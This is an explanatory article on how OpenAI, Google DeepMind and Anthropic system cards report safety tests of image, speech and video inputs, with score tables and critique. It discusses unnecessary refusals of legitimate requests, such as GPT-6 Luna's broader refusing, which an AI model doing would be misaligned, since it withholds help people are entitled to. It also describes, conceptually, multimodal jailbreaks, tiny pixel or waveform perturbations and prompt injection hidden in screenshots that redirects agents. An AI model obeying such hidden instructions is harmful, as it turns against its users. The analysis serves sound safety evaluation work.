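# How AI developers' system cards document safety testing of image, audio and video inputs

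## What is a system card, and why do images, audio and video need their own tests?

A system card is a document that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer publishes with a model to describe its safety tests, safeguards and known limits. Leading models now accept pictures as well as text, and some also accept speech and video. Each kind of input or output is called a modality, and a model that handles several is multimodal. A model may refuse a dangerous request in typed words but comply when the same request arrives as a photograph of a handwritten note, so text tests alone cannot establish how a model behaves with other inputs. System cards are most outside readers' main source of information on whether the developer tested those inputs.

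### From model cards to system cards

Before system cards, there were model cards, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted developers to release a short document with each trained model, stating what the model was for and how well it performed on different groups of people and under different conditions. One of their two sample cards, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, gave error rates by age and gender. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang still used the proposal as their baseline when they compared leading developers' documents in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025).

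A system card has a wider scope than a model card because it also covers system-level safeguards, which are the filters, monitors and account controls that surround a model, as distinct from its trained behaviour. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023 and a separate one that September for the version that accepted images. It introduces its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as a detailed report of its work to understand and mitigate the model's risks. Anthropic also uses the term system card, while Google DeepMind has kept the term model card for its shorter documents. The stated purpose of Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) is to give developers essential information in summary form, including known limitations. The terms are used loosely, and Don't Worry About the Vase's review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* calls an Anthropic document of more than 200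 pages a model card.

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. To apply these policies, developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give serious help with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks. The system card for a release then reports which thresholds, if any, the model has reached. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places the model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and explains that the framework therefore requires safeguards even for use inside OpenAI.

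System cards have several kinds of readers. Mamirov and colleagues mention regulators, and institutions such as hospitals and schools that need to know a model's risks before they use it. Independent reviewers also read the cards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, looked for what had changed in OpenAI's newest card, and Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, concentrated on the pages about biology. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarizes the launch of GPT-6 Astra in seven points for people who want a shorter account.

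No common standard sets out what a card must contain, apart from legal duties such as those in the European Union's AI Act. Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, along with documents for five leading models. They counted 947 different section names, and information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. They also built a score for how complete a developer's documentation is, with a quarter of the marks for safety evaluation. Developers earn marks for stating which inputs the model accepts, but no subsection covers whether they tested those inputs separately, so in principle a multimodal model could earn full marks on jailbreaks or disallowed content with text tests alone.

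Mamirov and colleagues also complain that documents rarely change when models do. The GPT-6 Astra card is a partial exception. In the four weeks after publication, OpenAI rewrote parts of the alignment section, corrected some health scores, and added appendices on other models and on a product. Two people who cite the card may therefore have read different versions.

### How a model takes in a picture, a sound or a video

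Before text reaches a language model's network, software splits it into short pieces, called tokens, and turns each one into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The network processes the sequence of vectors and predicts what comes next.

Pictures can enter the same sequence. In a common design, an encoder cuts the picture into small squares and produces one vector for each. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 by 16, gives 14 × 14 = 196 vectors. The network processes these together with the vectors for the user's typed words. Some developers train a model on text, pictures and sound jointly from the start, and others attach an encoder to a model that already handles text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes "native multimodal support for text, vision, and audio inputs".

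A model can receive sound in two ways. A separate speech recogniser may transcribe the recording, so the model receives ordinary text without the tone of voice, the background noise or most clues to who is speaking. Alternatively, an encoder cuts the sound into short slices, measures the strength of each frequency in each slice and passes the resulting vectors to the model, which then has access to those details. Video usually arrives as a series of still frames, with or without the soundtrack. NVIDIA's *Gemma 4 31B IT*, a page about one of Google DeepMind's open models, describes video input this way. The choice of frames matters for safety because a model may miss an event that falls between two frames, or pick up a frame that passes too quickly for a person to notice.

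Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on many examples of harmful requests with suitable replies. If most of the examples are typed, training ties the refusal mainly to the vectors that typed words produce. A photograph of the same words produces different vectors, which also vary with the handwriting, lighting and angle. The model may have learned from other training data to read the photograph, but not to refuse the request in it. An attacker can also change pixel values or a waveform in very small steps, and use software to search for changes that alter the model's response without a person noticing anything odd. Text offers less room for this because a swapped word is visible.

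Refusals may still carry over between types of input. Joint training may lead a model to represent a written word, the same word spoken and a picture of the object in similar ways, and a refusal could then apply to all three. Tests by outside researchers provide direct evidence of how far this happens.

### What a picture or a recording can do

A non-text input can raise a safety problem in four ways, and a test for one of them says little about the others.

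An image, audio or video input can carry a harmful request. For example, a user might photograph a written question about making a weapon, or speak it aloud. This is the simplest case to test because the request and the right answer are the same as in text, so the developer can convert existing text prompts into pictures or speech and compare the responses. Such an input may also be a jailbreak, meaning an input that the user writes or alters to get past the model's trained refusals.

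A prompt that combines text and an image can have a meaning that neither part has alone. Suppose a user types "write a joke about why these people should leave" and attaches a photograph of worshippers outside a mosque. The sentence does not mention religion, and the photograph shows an ordinary crowd. A filter that checks each part separately may pass both, although together they ask for hateful content. Converting text prompts into images will not produce such cases, so testers have to design the text and image together. OpenAI's image tests for GPT-6 Astra use disallowed requests that combine text and images, but that description does not show how many are harmful only in combination.

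An image can carry hidden instructions. Prompt injection usually means instructions placed in material the model reads, such as a web page or a screenshot, and meant to redirect it. The user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. OpenAI calls this "indirect" prompt injection, and uses "direct" for a user's attempt to override instructions from the developer or the system. The danger is greater with agents, which are models that take actions such as clicking, buying or sending email. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, covers a model that could carry out tasks through a remote visual browser. If an agent works from screenshots, any text on the screen could contain instructions, including text inside an advertisement or in a colour that a person would overlook.

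An image, audio clip or video can also show a real person or contain their voice. Even when the picture is harmless, the user may ask for something problematic, such as the name of a stranger on a train or a guess at somebody's religion or health. The person at risk is often neither the user nor the developer. A list of forbidden topics does not help much, because the right response depends on who is in the picture and why the user is asking. For example, describing a stranger's clothes to a blind user is useful, but naming that stranger may not be acceptable.

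One input can do several of these things at once. A screenshot of a social media page might show a private person's face and contain text meant to redirect an agent.

### Kinds of test

Developers examine these problems with two broad methods. The first, automated evaluation, runs a fixed set of test inputs through the model, and software, often another AI model called a grader, scores the responses. A common result is the safe-completion rate, the share of responses that do not break the developer's content policy; OpenAI's older cards call it not_unsafe. If 970 of 1,000 responses pass, the rate is 0.97. A fixed set lets a developer compare successive models easily. The score depends on which inputs are in the set and how well the grader judges, and grading is harder when the grader must interpret a picture as well as a reply.

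A model that refused every request could get a perfect safety score and be useless, so developers may also measure unnecessary refusals. Scores also depend on how hard the test cases are. OpenAI builds its main text test sets from cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average use.

Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or software, to make a model behave harmfully before others do. Unlike a fixed test set, a red-teamer can read the model's reply and try something else. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produce the harmful response or action. This figure means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the model withstands all *n* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 100,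 that is about 37%. Real attempts are seldom independent, because an attacker learns from each reply and some requests are easier to break than others, but a small success rate per attempt can still leave a large risk from a persistent attacker. OpenAI accounts for this in one of its jailbreak tests, where the model passes at a given number of attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them.

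The two methods overlap because developers can reuse successful attacks from red-teaming as a fixed set. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had attacker models write such a set, and took half of the prompts from an attacker that had not helped generate the training data. This helps detect whether the model has learned to resist only the attacks used in training. An external tester, a person or organization outside the developer with access to test the model, provides a different check because the developer does not choose every attack.

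Tests also differ in whether they include system-level safeguards. Testing the bare model measures only its trained behaviour, while testing with safeguards comes closer to what users encounter, because a filter may block a harmful reply that the model would have given. OpenAI ran its main safe-completion tests without these safeguards, to check the underlying behaviour, and ran its tests for users under 18 with the relevant protections in place. Both approaches are valid, but a reader who confuses them will misjudge the risk. A filter may also read only text, in which case a strong result for the complete system on typed requests gives no assurance about images or audio.

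Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. A test of the model without safeguards therefore applies to both, while a test with Fable's safeguards switched on does not show what an approved user of Mythos could obtain.

### The newest models and their documents

As of December 2026, the newest main models are GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic and Gemini 4 Neon from Google DeepMind. The table also includes Gemini 4 Argon because it is the only general Gemini 4 model listed in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

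| Model | Inputs accepted | Safety document | Date of document | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Text and images | GPT-6.2 System Card | 17 November 2026 | More than 22 pages; total unconfirmed |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Text and images | System card shared with Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Unconfirmed; the previous card has over 200 pages |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Unconfirmed | No card found | None | None |
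| Gemini 4 Argon | Unconfirmed | Model card | Updated 13 October 2026 | Unconfirmed |

The information on the first two models' inputs comes from TrustList, a software directory, rather than from the developers, so it warrants some caution. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) lists text and images as supported inputs and audio and video as unsupported. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) also lists text and images, which is consistent with Anthropic's announcement of improvements in vision.

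OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers both Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. According to Turner, biology alone takes up pages 7 to 22, so the full card is much longer than 22 pages. In the PDF of its predecessor, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapter on dangerous capabilities doesn't begin until page 71. The vision section begins on page 12, and the next chapter on page 13.

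Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed and quoted from Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* on 11 November, so the card was available by then. Anthropic's cards vary in length. The one for Fable 5, from June 2026, ran to 319 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The blank entries for Gemini 4 Neon are not evidence that Google DeepMind skipped any test. Google DeepMind's list has no card for Neon or for Gemini 4 Carbon, which the company opened to selected users in late October. But the latest entry on the list dates from 5 November, and Neon came out on 18 November, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. A card may have followed, or may exist elsewhere.

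The card for a main model also doesn't cover everything a developer offers, so readers looking for tests of speech or video have to check other cards too. OpenAI's voice model has its own, the GPT-Live-1.1 system card, which appears on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page beside a card for its image generator. Google DeepMind publishes separate cards for its Gemini audio models and for Gemini Omni Flash, which accepts text, images, audio and video.

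## What do OpenAI, Google and Anthropic report about harmful requests that include an image?

OpenAI publishes a score for each of several kinds of harmful request that combine text and an image. Google DeepMind publishes one figure, the change since an earlier model. Anthropic counted harmless responses to image prompts for Claude 3 in 2024, but it is unconfirmed whether its 2026 cards contain a similar result.

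### OpenAI's first image tests

OpenAI's September 2023 system card for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepted images, presented much of its evidence on harmful content as examples. The model refused some questions about hate symbols but answered others, and it could miss a symbol's modern hateful meaning if the symbol had an innocent history. It could also write songs or poems praising a hateful figure if the user supplied a picture without the name.

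OpenAI also converted existing harmful text requests into versions that combined text and images. GPT-4 picked out the most harmful short phrases in each request, OpenAI replaced them with pictures from the web, and people removed the versions that no longer worked. For example, a photograph of a weapon might replace its name. The remaining words and the picture could each look harmless, even though together they made the same request as the original text.

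After OpenAI trained the model on these examples, it refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. The test was fairly favourable because the training had covered the same kind of prompt. This refusal rate also differs from the safe-completion rate in OpenAI's newer cards, which counts safe and useful answers as successes as well as refusals.

OpenAI added a filter for photographs of written requests. Software read any words in the image, and a moderation system scored them as if the user had typed them. The filter would catch a photographed question about making a bomb, but it would have no words to read if the user showed a picture of a weapon instead of naming it.

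### The image test OpenAI uses now

OpenAI introduced its current image test, a set of disallowed requests that combine text and an image, with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It reports the results as a safe-completion rate. The GPT-5.6 card describes the test in one sentence and does not give the number of cases, the source of the images or the instructions to the grader.

A response can pass because the model recognises the harmful request and either declines or offers safe help, such as directing a person at risk of self-harm to a crisis line. It can also pass because the model misreads the picture and gives a harmless, irrelevant reply. A model with poor vision could therefore score well on this test, and a later model could score worse only because it understands more of the pictures.

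For GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, the test had six categories. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a page on a third-party benchmark site, lists these scores as percentages:

| Category | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5 main | GPT-5 thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 98.9 | 93.5 | 98.6 | 96.8 |
| Extremism | 96.4 | 96.2 | 99.1 | 98.0 |
| Illicit content | 94.6 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
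| Attack planning | 95.6 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Self-harm | 98.0 | 98.2 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| Erotic content | 99.5 | 98.7 | 99.4 | 99.4 |

GPT-5 improved most over GPT-4o in illicit content and attack planning. GPT-4o gave an unsafe response in 5.4% of the illicit content cases, compared with 1.4% for the main GPT-5 model. These two categories are missing from both GPT-5.6 tables, which cover only hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content.

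OpenAI does not explain why the vision sections of those cards omit attack planning and illicit content. In the GPT-6 Astra card, it said it had retired two prompt injection tests because models had almost stopped failing them. The same reason could explain the missing attack planning test, on which both GPT-5 models scored 100. It explains the missing illicit content test less well, because the GPT-5 models scored lower on that test than on those for self-harm and erotic content, which OpenAI kept. OpenAI may also still run both tests without publishing the results.

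The simplest example of a harmful image request is a photo of a question about making a weapon, which would most naturally fall under the omitted category, illicit content. The GPT-5.6 tables therefore don't show how often the models answer such questions.

The text tests in the same cards are broader, covering eight categories. Four of these are missing from the image table: violent illicit behaviour, nonviolent illicit behaviour, gore, and sexual content involving minors. In the text tests, the July models did worst on gore, with scores of 0.708 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.600 for Terra and 0.585 for Luna. Laws in many countries forbid people to possess the images needed for a direct test of sexual content involving minors.

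### The GPT-5.6 results

OpenAI published image scores for GPT-5.6 twice in the summer of 2026. The July card covers seven models, from GPT-5.1 to the three GPT-5.6 models, and all 28 scores lie between 0.966 and 0.999. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three, scored 0.999 on hate, 0.975 on extremism, 0.989 on self-harm and 0.986 on erotic content. Luna, the small model, had the lowest score, on extremism. OpenAI concluded that the new models generally performed on par with earlier ones and that the minor regressions were not statistically significant.

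In August OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, its model for everyday ChatGPT conversations, with new versions of Sol and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that update, gives these image scores:

| Model | Hate | Extremism | Self-harm | Erotic content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.871 | 0.998 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.997 | 0.969 | 0.868 | 0.984 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | 0.994 | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.999 |
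| GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.938 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 0.986 | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 0.984 | 0.930 | 0.909 | 0.994 |

Self-harm is the weakest category for every model in this table. The August version of Sol gave an unsafe response in 7.7% of self-harm cases, compared with 1.1% for the July version. The two are different models, and OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because most everyday use happens there. OpenAI also warns that policies, graders and test sets change between cards, so the gap could come from the model, the lower reasoning settings or the test itself. Whatever the cause, the July figure is not a reliable guide to the August model.

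The self-harm scores for images closely follow those for text. Across the six models in the August card, the text scores were 0.846, 0.844, 0.875, 0.937, 0.934 and 0.932. Text and image scores both improved sharply with the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant and stayed below that level in the August models. This pattern suggests that training against harmful self-harm responses carried over from text to images, but OpenAI may also have trained on self-harm images.

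For extremism requests that include an image, Luna gave an unsafe response in 7.0% of cases, up from 1.8% for the June model. OpenAI calls this a minor regression of low statistical significance. Sol's rate was 5.0%, which OpenAI does not consider significantly different from 1.8%. If nearly tripling the failure rate is not a significant change, the test is probably too small to detect changes that would matter to users. Sol's score for extremism in text also fell, from 0.943 to 0.906, so the weakness may not be limited to images.

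Sol scored 0.950 on extremist images and 0.906 on extremist text, but the image cases may have been easier. OpenAI chose the text cases for their difficulty and does not say in the vision section that it chose the image cases the same way, so the scores don't show that Sol handles extremist images better.

### GPT-6 and later models

The main text of the GPT-6 Astra card, which is roughly 250,000 characters long, covers the image test in three sentences and one table. OpenAI reports that Astra generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, and that a regression on hate was not statistically significant. The scores in the table are unconfirmed, but Sol's July results limit how much Astra could have gained. If the test and the version of Sol were the same as in July, Astra could have improved by at most 2.5 percentage points in any category (extremism), and by at most 1.1 points on self-harm.

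In an appendix added on 22 September, OpenAI reports on two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Both performed about as well as their GPT-5.6 counterparts on the image test, with significant improvements on erotic content and no significant regressions. These scores are also unconfirmed.

The image test is now a regular part of OpenAI's releases. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, has a section on vision, as does *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. It is unconfirmed whether there was an image test for GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest main model, or what the results were.

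A score near 1 on this test is weak evidence that a model would resist a determined attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol passed at least 97.5% of the cases in every category of the July image test, but the Astra card reports that it resisted only 5.8% of typed jailbreaks on high-risk biology and 59.0% of those on cybersecurity. Astra resisted 97.3% and 91.5%, respectively. Sol's jailbreak results are low partly because OpenAI designed the attacks to beat models like it. OpenAI does not describe the image test as adversarial, and it publishes no image scores alongside these jailbreak results.

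One of OpenAI's dangerous-capability evaluations, Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology, asks models to solve practical laboratory problems using pictures as well as text. GPT-6 Sol answered 50.6% of the questions correctly on the first attempt and Luna 49.1%, both above the 31% that OpenAI uses as an indicator of High capability. The test measures what a model knows and can work out, so a higher score means greater potential danger if safeguards fail.

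The models can therefore use pictures in a field where OpenAI regards their help as potentially dangerous, but the published image categories do not include biology. In the September appendix, GPT-6 Sol responded safely to 99.8% of severe biological requests, but the table does not report requests with images separately. OpenAI already has a multimodal virology test and a biology refusal test, so it could combine the two. The result would be more informative than another score of 0.99 on hate.

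### Refusing too much, and ordinary use

OpenAI's image test counts refusals as safe and does not penalise unnecessary ones. For example, a teacher might photograph a symbol scratched into a desk and ask whether it belongs to an extremist group. A refusal would count as safe but would not help the teacher. To detect unnecessary refusals, OpenAI would need to test the model on harmless image requests that look suspicious and measure how often it helps.

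OpenAI does measure unnecessary refusals more generally. It reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and is more helpful with legitimate ones. The results for the cheaper models are mixed. GPT-5.6 Luna avoided unnecessary refusals on 98.9% of harmless biology prompts, compared with 95.8% for GPT-6 Luna, but safe responses to severe biology requests rose from 94.6% to 98.5%. OpenAI notes that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher jailbreak scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse, even when requests are legitimate. That tendency would also raise its image scores, and readers could not detect it from the image table alone.

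The test scores also do not show how often harmful image exchanges occur in practice. For text, OpenAI estimates this before release by having the new model write a new final reply in past ChatGPT conversations, then using software to label the results. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 per 100,000 replies from Sol would break its harassment policy. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI left out multimodal conversations, so these estimates do not cover requests with images.

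### Google DeepMind's single figure

Google DeepMind reports harmful image requests in one row of a table called "Image to Text Safety", where the input includes an image and the output is text. The row appears among the automated safety results in the Gemini 3 Pro card of November 2025. All of the figures compare that model with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Evaluation | Change from Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
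| Text to text safety | −10.4% |
| Multilingual safety | +0.2% (non-egregious) |
| Image to text safety | +3.1% (non-egregious) |
| Tone of refusals | +7.9% |
| Unjustified refusals | +3.7% (non-egregious) |

Google DeepMind describes the image row only as an automated evaluation of its safety policies, which cover child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. The card does not break down the image result by policy, so an improvement on one could hide a decline on another.

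The +3.1% for images is almost certainly a regression, although the plus sign makes it look like an improvement. In a footnote, Google DeepMind defines a positive number as an improvement for tone and instruction following, but does not mention safety. Google DeepMind concludes that Gemini 3 Pro is safer overall than its predecessor, which makes sense only if the −10.4% for text means fewer violations. By the same convention, +3.1% means more violations with images. The label "non-egregious" also suggests a regression, since there would be no reason to attach it to an improvement. The card marks improvements in green and regressions in red, but the colour of this cell is unconfirmed.

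If so, Gemini 3 Pro became considerably safer with text but somewhat less safe with images. A developer that tested only text would have seen only the improvement. The two test sets may differ in difficulty and subject, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the image, but it is a good reason to report image results in a separate row.

Google DeepMind reports the change in percentage points but omits Gemini 2.5 Pro's violation rate, so the card doesn't show how serious the regression was. If Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the policies in 1% of image cases, an increase of 3.1 points would make violations about four times as common. If it broke them in 20%, the same increase would raise the rate to 23.1%, or by less than a sixth.

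Google DeepMind staff reviewed the flagged responses and found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives, where the software flagged an acceptable response, or not egregious, meaning real violations that the reviewers considered minor. The card gives no count for either, so it is hard to say how much of the 3.1 points would remain after correction. Specialist teams also tried to make the model misbehave and found safety similar to or better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's across the content policies, but the card again gives no separate result for images.

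The figure for unjustified refusals is ambiguous, but it probably means that Gemini 3 Pro refused slightly more harmless requests. The table describes the test as measuring the model's ability to respond to borderline prompts while remaining safe, which suggests that a higher number is better. But the footnote does not list this test among those where a positive number is an improvement, and the figure carries the "non-egregious" label. The card does not report how many of the borderline prompts, if any, contained images.

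The image row has changed little in later cards. Google DeepMind reported a change of −0.33% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, no change for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.0 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The figure for Gemini 4 is unconfirmed. Under the same sign convention, Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed only about a tenth of its predecessor's apparent decline.

Adding these changes together would not give a sound running total, because each card has its own comparison model and the Flash models are a smaller, faster line than Pro. Google DeepMind also revises its tests, and warned in the Gemini 3 Pro card that the results were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. "No change" means that a model did as well as the one before it, but the cards do not give the earlier model's violation rate, so readers cannot tell whether either model rarely broke the policies.

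### Anthropic's published figures

Anthropic's clearest result is in its Claude 3 model card, published in March 2024. Anthropic gave the models 378 prompts that combined images and text, on subjects such as hate speech, weapons and fraud. Claude 3 Opus responded harmlessly to 370 of them (97.9%), and the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet to 375 (99.2%).

Anthropic gave the number of prompts, so readers can see how little separated the two models. Opus failed eight times and Sonnet three times, and a few different prompts could have changed the order. Without the number of cases, OpenAI's score of 0.986 for erotic images could mean seven failures in 500 cases or 70 in 5,000. Like OpenAI's scores, the Claude 3 result is limited because a harmless response may be unhelpful.

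It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic continued this test in its system cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, and Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The Claude 3 figures don't show how current models perform, because Anthropic has since changed both the models and their safeguards. For a Fable 5.2 result to be useful, Anthropic would also have to report whether Fable's extra safeguards were switched on.

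## What do they report about speech and video?

OpenAI has published safety scores for spoken requests since 2024. Google DeepMind's voice model cards from March and August 2026 describe safety tests in general terms and give no results. Developers report even less on video. Gemini models accept video, but the safety tables for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash have no row for it. The nearest thing to a published safety test on video comes from robotics and covers physical accidents rather than harmful requests.

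### OpenAI's first speech tests

GPT-4o processes text, pictures and sound in a single neural network, so it can respond to a recording without a separate speech recogniser. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes how OpenAI tested the model's responses to speech using safety prompts it already had for text. A text-to-speech system called Voice Engine read each prompt aloud, GPT-4o replied, and software scored a transcript of the reply by the same rules as for a typed conversation.

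Because the text and audio tests use the same words, any difference in the scores should come from the speech or from a fault in the synthetic voice. OpenAI found little difference, with GPT-4o avoiding unsafe responses in 95% of the text cases and 93% of the audio cases. It avoided unnecessary refusals in 81% of the text cases and 82% of the audio cases. OpenAI concluded that the refusals it had trained in text carried over to speech.

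In another set of results, in an appendix to the card, audio has a safety score of 1.0 and text has 0.99. Audio also matched or beat text in all six high-severity categories, which include extremist propaganda and instructions for self-harm. OpenAI describes both tests in almost the same words and does not explain why the results differ. The main table shows more failures for both text and audio, so its prompts were probably harder. On those prompts, 5% of responses to text were unsafe, compared with 7% of responses to speech.

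As with OpenAI's image scores, a model that misunderstands the input can still pass. OpenAI says some errors could come from Voice Engine, which cannot sensibly read out equations or computer code. OpenAI left out such prompts or adapted them first.

### What synthetic speech leaves out

OpenAI acknowledged that testing with text-to-speech audio might miss the effects of intonation, emotional tone, background noise and several people speaking at once. A text-to-speech system normally produces one clear voice with no background noise, whereas real users mumble, cry and talk over the television.

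During internal tests and red-teaming, OpenAI saw signs that GPT-4o's safety training held up less well when the recording was poor or contained noise or echoes. It saw a similar effect when the model was interrupted while speaking. OpenAI calls the evidence on recording quality anecdotal and gives no figures. The 93% applies to clean speech, and these observations suggest that the score would have been lower with poor recordings or interruptions.

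Tone can also change what counts as a good response. "I won't need it after tonight" could be about a borrowed ladder, but the same words in a sobbing voice might call for concern. A typed prompt has no tone, so the text-to-speech system has to supply one. Testers could generate a sobbing voice or add the sound of a fight next door, but they would need new rules for judging the reply, because the existing ones cover only the words.

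Accent is easier to test with generated speech. OpenAI used Voice Engine to generate prompts in 27 English voices, based on speakers from a wide range of countries, and in three of its standard voices. It found no overall difference between voices in when GPT-4o complied or refused. The test covered only English. It also used the same script for every voice, so it left out the differences in grammar and word choice that often accompany an accent.

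OpenAI scored only the words of GPT-4o's replies, except in tests of the sound itself, such as those for voice cloning. A reply with acceptable words in a menacing tone would therefore pass.

### GPT-Live's real and synthetic prompts

In July 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Live-1, its default voice model for paying users, and GPT-Live-1 mini, the default for free users. Both can listen while speaking and can delegate more complex work to OpenAI's other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports scores with this delegation switched on, as in ordinary use, so another model may have contributed to a good score.

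OpenAI created two new sets of tests. The production set uses recordings from users who chose to share their voice conversations, which OpenAI processed to reduce personal information. For the synthetic set, OpenAI generated prompts from its safety policies to target rare and difficult cases, then converted them into speech. The tables compare GPT-Live with the models behind Advanced Voice Mode (AVM), OpenAI's earlier voice feature. Higher scores are better, and they appear to be safe-completion rates, although OpenAI does not name the measure.

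The production prompts gave these results, starting with the category where GPT-Live-1 improved most on AVM:

| Category | GPT-Live-1 | AVM | GPT-Live-1 mini | AVM mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Self-harm | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Sexual content | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
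| Emotional reliance | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The synthetic prompts, ordered the same way, covered two more categories:

| Category | GPT-Live-1 | AVM | GPT-Live-1 mini | AVM mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Mental health | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Self-harm | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Sexual content | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
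| Emotional reliance | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Hate | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Personal data | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

The largest improvement on real recordings is in illicit behaviour, which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 image tables don't cover. AVM gave unsafe responses to 26% of these prompts, compared with 3% for GPT-Live-1. For the mini models, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

The choice of prompts probably exaggerates these gains. OpenAI built each production category around cases where AVM was not yet giving ideal responses. If two models are equally safe overall but fail on different prompts, a test made from one model's failures will make the other look better. The synthetic set has a milder form of this bias because it concentrates on areas where OpenAI expected its existing models to do badly. Illicit behaviour changed enough in both sets that GPT-Live is very likely safer than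 AVM in that category, but the difference in ordinary use could be smaller.

This bias makes the result for emotional reliance, a user's unhealthy dependence on the model, more worrying. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82, below AVM's 0.88, even though OpenAI had picked the prompts to target AVM's weaknesses. OpenAI calls this a slight regression that is not statistically significant, which suggests that the category has few prompts, like those in the image test. GPT-Live-1 failed on 18% of these prompts and the mini model on 22%.

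On synthetic prompts, by contrast, the emotional reliance score rose from 0.72 to 0.91. The new models improved in all 16 synthetic comparisons but in only six of the 12 production ones. OpenAI explains that the synthetic prompts contain clear risks built in on purpose, while real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and may include persistent attempts to steer the model. It adds that failures in real conversations can be subtler and less severe. This explanation fits emotional reliance well, because dependence usually develops gradually, while a synthetic prompt can state it outright. The production score of 0.82 is therefore a better guide to how GPT-Live treats lonely users.

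The GPT-Live card lacks two comparisons that OpenAI made in 2024. It has no text scores for the same prompts, so readers cannot tell whether a spoken request succeeds more often than a typed one. It also has no score for unnecessary refusals, which could account for part of the 0.97 on illicit behaviour. Neither table has a separate row for extremism or for sexual content involving minors, both of which the GPT-4o appendix scored. Some of those cases may be counted under hate and sexual content.

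### Did GPT-Live receive sound or text?

The production results are hard to interpret because OpenAI writes in the card that, after collecting the recordings, it would "transcribe the audio, generate the model's response, and evaluate that response for safety".

The order suggests that GPT-Live received a transcript. In that case, the test measures how the model responds to the words people speak, including their slang and half-finished sentences, but not to the sound of their voices. OpenAI may instead have given the model the recording and used the transcript only for grading or for removing personal details, which would better fit the heading "Voice-Native Evaluations". For the synthetic prompts, OpenAI states that it used the speech as audio input.

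If the model did receive transcripts, neither set tests how it responds to a real person's voice, because the production set would contain only users' words and the synthetic set has only generated voices. The model would then treat a user who sounds drunk, frightened or about ten years old the same as anyone else who used those words. This matters most for self-harm and emotional reliance, where a user's voice may reveal more than their words.

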